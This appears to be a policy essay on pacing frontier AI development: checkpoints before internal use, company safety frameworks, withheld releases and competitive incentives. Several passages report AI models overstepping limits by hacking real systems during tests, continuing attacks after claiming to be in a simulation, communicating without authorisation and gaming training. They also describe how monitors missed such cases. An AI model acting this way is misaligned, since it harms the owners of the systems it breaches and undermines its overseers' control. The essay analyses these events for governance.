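Anthropic began its review on 23 July and found the first three cases a day later, among 141,006 test runs. The earliest of these dated from April. Anthropic could at first reach only two victims, and neither had noticed anything. The review missed the Opus 4.6 case, from January, which staff found in August while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, according to the company's account and *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026).

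In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models. It changed its mind by September, and now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were too willing to risk harm to finish a task. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Closing the internet connection would have prevented all four incidents but left this fault in the models.

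Anthropic paused hacking tests and some of its riskier reinforcement learning, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It then added a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside organisations that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now check that the environment is sealed, tell the model which systems it may access, and monitor it throughout.

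Axios reports that Meta has said its models also hacked real systems during tests before release. GPT-5.6 Sol, like Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions in AISI's own tests, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026).

The incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic were triggered by tasks the models could not complete. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the break-in came from a set of 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. At Anthropic, three of the four incidents began after a model failed to reach its assigned target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software kept the task going.

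All of this happened during safety tests, so a government that required more hacking tests before release without setting rules for how to run them could increase the danger.

### AI research and the wait before release

METR's argument becomes more important as AI does more AI research. A company that uses a new model to improve its next one benefits from that model before any customer pays for it. The longer it delays release, the more progress it makes without outsiders seeing it.

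That hidden lead depends on the pace of progress as well as the length of the wait. Suppose a company uses each model internally for three months before releasing it. If progress becomes twice as fast, those three months bring as much improvement as six months did before.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Over 11 weeks, METR's staff studied internal performance data, training compute and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Across that range, three months of internal use would bring as much progress as 3.3 to 8.7 months at the old pace. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier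 work may be slower. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress accelerating further over the next year.

There is less evidence that the wait between first internal use and release has grown. Developers seldom say when they first used a model internally, and competition gives them a strong reason to release quickly. However, some of the models that matter most to this argument are never released. A check at release would not have covered the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI did not intend to sell, or Anthropic's internal research model, which was about as capable as Mythos 5.

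### Which rules cover internal use?

Most of the laws described earlier begin to apply when a company releases a model. California's SB 53 is a partial exception because it requires a large developer's published framework to explain how the developer manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The law does not specify which internal uses are too dangerous.

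The EU's code of practice ties its full assessment to a model's release on the European market, so a research model that nobody will sell may not get one.

The Trump administration finished designing its voluntary hacking tests days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins, according to the Reuters report *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The tests don't require a company to do anything before its own staff start using a model. The SAFE AI Act would, but it is still a draft.

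The companies' own rules go further. OpenAI required Astra to pass alignment tests before internal use, and it monitors Astra-class models whenever they use tools, not only in training and tests. Anthropic has extended its after-the-fact monitoring of transcripts to most internal work by AI agents. It has also said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

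The threshold for AI-driven research in Anthropic's safety framework also applies whether or not a model is released. The company reaches it if overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) thinks the company has already crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its study.

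Companies can change most of these rules whenever they like, and there is no agreed rule about which incidents they must disclose to the public. In September, outside researchers reported about 18,000 posts that AI agents had left on a little-known German wiki. OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved. According to Muncaster, the company said AI developers still had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that appears in training, evaluation or use, and promised to propose one. California requires companies to report critical incidents, but this covers only the most serious cases.

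### Would earlier checks slow safety research?

Safety researchers also need new models, so if a company keeps a model from its staff until it has passed a series of tests, the people studying its faults have to wait too. OpenAI says its response to the break-in significantly delayed frontier research, and some of its research was still waiting for better security in late August. Anthropic's pause stopped one kind of safety work, the testing of unreleased models' hacking ability by outsiders.

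A company can avoid much of this delay by giving different groups access to a new model at different times. Safety staff could study it in an isolated environment before anyone uses it to write production code or speed up other research. This rule might even help safety research by giving those staff a head start.

Ordinary safeguards can hide what a model can do, but removing them makes a test more dangerous. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Isolation and live monitoring avoid most of this conflict because they restrict where the model can act without making it less likely to attempt the task.

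Monitoring is not reliable enough to replace isolation. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on records of its own incidents, the monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true.

Early checks can also save time. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to game its training, so it discarded three days of reinforcement learning and resumed from an earlier copy. In April it stopped changing its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating. A month is a long time for a frontier developer, but repairing a finished model would probably have taken longer. Anthropic suspects that the flaws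 it missed contributed to the later break-ins.

### Can a regulator see inside development?

Another objection is that regulators can judge a finished product but cannot follow thousands of experiments inside a company. METR's experience partly supports this. For its industry-wide assessment, it let any company withdraw without explanation, and it left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's written report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing.

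Deeper access led to a different problem in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that there were redactions. A government inspector could similarly see confidential evidence and publish a conclusion. The public would have to trust the inspector but would not have to rely entirely on the company.

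Getting a warning in time is a harder problem. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. But 16 weeks had passed and Anthropic had released newer models, so if the risk had been high, the warning would have come too late.

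A company also cannot tell a regulator what it has not understood. OpenAI's managers did not understand what their colleagues had seen in May, and Anthropic's first search missed an incident. Anthropic's September agreement with METR deals with part of this problem, because it covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information.

The objection is strong against asking officials to approve every experiment, but much weaker against asking them to verify simple facts, such as whether a test environment had internet access, whether the monitors were running, and how long staff took to respond to an alarm. An inspector could check these facts in logs without deciding whether the model was safe.

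### Better checkpoints

The events of 2026 suggest several moments for a check. The table gives rough judgements of what each could prevent.

| Moment | What to check | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Before a large training run | Security of the weights, and a forecast of the model's abilities | Theft |
| Throughout reinforcement learning | Tasks that reward cheating, and signs that the model is getting around its limits | Faults that training makes worse |
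| Before any test with tools and reduced safeguards | Isolation, clear limits, live monitoring, and whether the tasks can be solved | Break-ins like those of 2026 |
| Before wide internal use | Results of alignment tests, and who may use the model for what | Misuse by staff and unauthorised actions |
| Before the model does a large share of AI research | An outside estimate of how much it speeds up progress | Rapid gains that outsiders have not seen |

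The check before risky tests has the best evidence. It would probably have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, and it is a much smaller burden than pausing training. OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier the company had tested, so isolation alone was not enough there, but monitoring and a way for agents to abandon impossible tasks might have been.

The next checks come during reinforcement learning. OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to its research model. A single test at the start would have shown little of this, so developers have to monitor training continuously, and someone must have the authority to stop the run.

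The start of wide internal use is the best point for a company to make a formal decision about a model, and for a law to require one. The date is fairly clear, the decision would cover models that will never go on sale, and the developer can still return to training without disappointing customers. A company could evade such a rule by calling its use an experiment, so the law would have to define wide use by the number of staff or agents involved, or by their access.

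The check before training is essential for security but less useful as a test of the model, because forecasts of what a new model will do are often wrong. An outside estimate of how fast research is moving would be valuable, but METR needed 11 weeks to produce one for a single company. A company could use such estimates to decide when to stop only if they were continuous, or at least much faster.

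## When will a company hold a model back?

A check before wide internal use, or at any other point, is useful only if the company will act on a bad result. Most leading developers have promised to do so in their safety frameworks. In 2026, however, some decisions to hold a model back did not follow from those promises, and one company dropped its most important promise.

### How a safety framework should work

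METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety frameworks in 2023, and twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A typical framework begins by describing an ability that would make a model dangerous. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for example, if it gives meaningful help to someone with only basic technical training who wants to create a known biological threat.

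The company then tests whether a new model has that ability. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must add safeguards, including protections against theft of the weights and misuse by customers. If the safeguards are not good enough, the company must stop.

METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting a release and eight set conditions for halting development. Some companies, including Amazon and xAI, said when they would hold back a release but not when they would stop developing a model.

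The table compares Anthropic's current policy with the versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks that METR examined in December 2025.

| Framework | What counts as dangerous | What the company must do | Rule for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Thresholds that include automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons | Publish regular reports on its overall risk | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in version 3.0 |
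| OpenAI, version 2 | "High" and "Critical" levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | Add safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | No release at High until the safeguards are sufficient |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Add security and safeguards against misuse | Conditions for halting both release and development |

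Google DeepMind sets its levels by identifying the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then asking what minimum abilities each would require. This method is sensible for familiar dangers but does little to address unforeseen ones.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell short. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains why the company dropped this commitment. Anthropic now argues that some promises make sense only if other companies match them. A careful company that pauses alone will fall behind, it argues, and it believes this would be bad for safety. It therefore turned some measures into recommendations for the whole industry, including a demanding standard for protecting model weights from theft.

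Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had. It also began publishing a list of nonbinding safety goals and Risk Reports, which assess the company's overall risk instead of one model's. It promised to match a competitor's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same. Anthropic says that in April it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's public mission, to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July and still has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

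Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that many people had made important decisions based on the old promises, and that the new policy is designed above all for flexibility. Anthropic's reasoning is plausible, since a company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a less careful one. But every competitor can reason the same way. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. If each company's caution depends on the others', one careless release can lead them all to loosen their rules.

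### Grading the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the task does not fully explain the low marks.

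The companies scored lowest in areas that matter a great deal when deciding whether to delay a release. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. Many used phrases like "may consider" for actions as important as pausing development. It was often unclear who made the final decision or who could veto it. Seven companies scored zero on internal audits, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero.

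Some commitments had also become weaker over time without a clear justification. A reader who has only the latest version of a framework cannot easily tell whether the company weakened a commitment because it had learned something or because it was no longer willing to keep it.

The percentages deserve less weight. Most of the researchers worked at SaferAI, and their criteria build on a standard that one of them had helped to write. Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they accept that a company may do more or less than it has written down. Two months later, Anthropic replaced its framework, which had scored highest. The finding about vague wording is more useful, particularly now that California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, because a promise to consider something is hard to break.

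### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model was so good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks that a general release could have helped criminals before anyone fixed the flaws. Anthropic noted in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. In the best-known case of 2026, then, a company's leaders held a model back on their own judgement rather than because a test result crossed a threshold and triggered a rule.

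Anthropic let the partners in a programme called Project Glasswing use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. The partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Meanwhile, Anthropic tested new cybersecurity safeguards on Opus 4.7, a less capable model that it did sell. It also used the interpretability tools described earlier to study the early versions' cover-ups.

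The restriction on this class of model lasted about two months, until Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Fable 5's stronger safeguards let the company widen access without giving every customer the model's full hacking ability, though the government's export controls soon interrupted sales.

It is hard to say how much the interval improved security. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) credits defenders using Claude with finding more than 33,000 critical and high-severity flaws in widely used software. That figure is not limited to Mythos Preview or to those two months, and it counts flaws whether or not anyone has fixed them. Attackers can still use the ones that remain unfixed.

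Other developers also limited the head start, because holding back a model gives defenders only as much time as competitors need to catch up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same spring, did about as well as Mythos Preview in AISI's simulated network attack. AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, so downloadable models of similar skill could be expected between August and November.

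Waiting was also easier for Anthropic than it would usually be. It could still supply the model to some of the world's largest technology firms, and its ordinary customers had other Claude models to use. Withholding a model from everyone, including its own researchers, would be a much greater sacrifice.

### What Anthropic delayed in November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed principles for a federal law and described steps Anthropic had already taken towards them. The steps restrict different things, though some press reports described them as a single pause.

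| Measure | What has to wait | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | The start of the next model's pretraining, from November to January | Other research and development |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models, until filters against misuse improve | Sales of existing models |
| 14-day wait, as an experiment | Using each new frontier model for capabilities research, which aims to make later models more capable | The same research with older models |

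Amodei said the pretraining delay was mainly meant to improve alignment and the security of the weights. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if not satisfied by January. The release pause had a more specific cause. According to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers did not meet the standard that more capable models require. It had also limited one frontier model's use inside the company while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

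Anthropic reassigned staff as well as delaying the release of its next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. METR, SecureBio and Accenture had evaluators inside the company with roughly the same access as employees.

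A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), asked how anyone could know whether the pause was real, since Anthropic might have just finished a pretraining run and be using its computing power for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose a false pause. The embedded evaluators could settle the question more reliably if Anthropic lets them publish when it had planned to start training and what its computers did instead.

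These events make Anthropic's written policy look like a poor guide to what the company will do. It dropped its promise to pause in February, but halted some training after the summer's break-ins and delayed pretraining in November. It had previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its safeguards (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Pausing without having promised to is better than breaking a promise to pause, but outsiders cannot plan around it. Anthropic aims to have a written policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*).

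### Why six weeks may buy only a few days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project disagrees. Lifland reports that, in the project's model of AI progress, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

The main reason is that Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep developing better training methods during the six weeks, and the next pretraining run can use what they discover. The company mainly loses the extra progress it would have made by having the new model sooner.

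A simplified calculation shows how the loss can be so small. Suppose the new model would make research 5% faster. If the company gets it 42 days late, it loses 5% of 42 days' work, or about two days. If it stopped all its research for those 42 days instead, it would lose all 42. The 5% is invented, and the project's own model is far more detailed.

The answer changes if the delayed model would itself be dangerous. A six-week delay would then postpone that danger by up to six weeks, whatever happened to the rest of the research. Lifland also thinks the modeled effect of the delay is slightly too small.

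A rule that applies to every new model has a larger effect, because each delay also slows the work that leads to the next model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) calculated how much such delays would postpone superintelligence. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) examined a cap on the share of a company's computing power used for capabilities research.

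| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that automates nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
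| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap from January 2027 | Intelligence explosion | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

Even the waits have a limited effect, because researchers carry on with the last model they were allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, and Larsen and Dean published their estimate through the project, so the figures do not independently confirm one another. All the figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how much AI speeds up its own development.

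The delay could still be worthwhile. METR argued earlier that security must be ready before training produces weights worth stealing. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to finish its security work, it lowers the risk of theft, even if the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two days. The two-day estimate is a good reply to anyone who thinks the delay gives society much more time to prepare, but it is little help in judging whether the next model will be better protected.

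### What competition does to testing time

Journalists have repeatedly reported that companies shortened tests to meet a launch date. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, down from months. OpenAI said it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

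That reply is reasonable for tests a computer can run and score, but less convincing for tests that need experts to explore a model's behaviour or check a repair.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who say that the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast. If the people closest to the models think so, why do their employers not wait to release them?

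### Two companies that would both prefer to wait

Suppose two companies, A and B, have each finished a model that needs another three months of safety work. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for each company, counting profits, reputation and the risk of a disaster that would hurt them both. A's number comes first.

| | B waits | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
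| A releases now | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

Each company gets 8 if both wait and 4 if both release. But if B waits, A can get 10 by releasing now. If B releases, A gets 4 by releasing too and only 2 by waiting. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. So both release and get 4, though each would have got 8 if both had waited.

This can happen even if neither company is reckless and both sincerely support a joint delay. According to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI believes AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it.

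A law can change the result by penalising early release. If the penalty is worth more than 2, waiting becomes the better choice whatever the other company does. The law need not ban release, but it works only if companies expect regulators to enforce it. Amodei wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports that power but warns that officials will have to make contested judgements because nobody can yet assess these risks well.

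Liability works similarly if a company expects to pay at least as much for the harm from an early release as it gains from that release. A company may not expect to pay that much for the worst disasters, because the damage could far exceed what it owns. Amodei argues that liability cannot ensure safety by itself, and that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points.

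Cautious customers can help, but perhaps only partly. Suppose they avoid untested models, so that releasing alone is worth 7 instead of 10. A now prefers to wait if B waits. But if B releases, A still does better by releasing too, because cautious customers then have no tested model to choose. Customer demand makes a joint delay possible in this example, but each company must still trust the other to wait.

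Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies partly on such pressures. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% after the November delay was announced, so investors did not seem to punish it. One morning's share price is weak evidence, especially as rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough had circulated that weekend. Mowshowitz objects that leading the industry towards better safety practices also means leading it towards superintelligence, and he considers Anthropic's best practices still badly inadequate.

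### Could the companies agree on limits?

A promise to wait doesn't change the numbers in the table, but companies may still keep it if they expect to deal with each other again. If A breaks the agreement, it gains 2 once, but it loses 4 on each later release if B stops waiting too. Companies that release models every few weeks have many chances to punish a broken promise.

This incentive disappears if one company thinks the next model could win it the race. An AI that automated AI research might give its owner such a lead that no competitor could retaliate. Companies are therefore most likely to abandon a voluntary agreement when waiting matters most.

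Companies must also be able to check on each other. Anybody can see a release, but few outsiders can see a training run or the research a company does with an unreleased model. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor verify the figures. The September accord calls for audits, but it is voluntary.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to train models with perplexity below a certain level until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help but prefer other limits. Perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not measure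 progress made after pretraining. A company could also cheat by making its model worse at predicting some unimportant feature of text, which would raise the model's perplexity without making it much less capable.

An agreement among American companies would not cover Chinese companies. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a joint six-week delay would use up about 12% to 23% of that lead if Chinese developers kept working at full speed. He considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement, because the American lead is much shorter than the slowdown Lifland thinks is needed.
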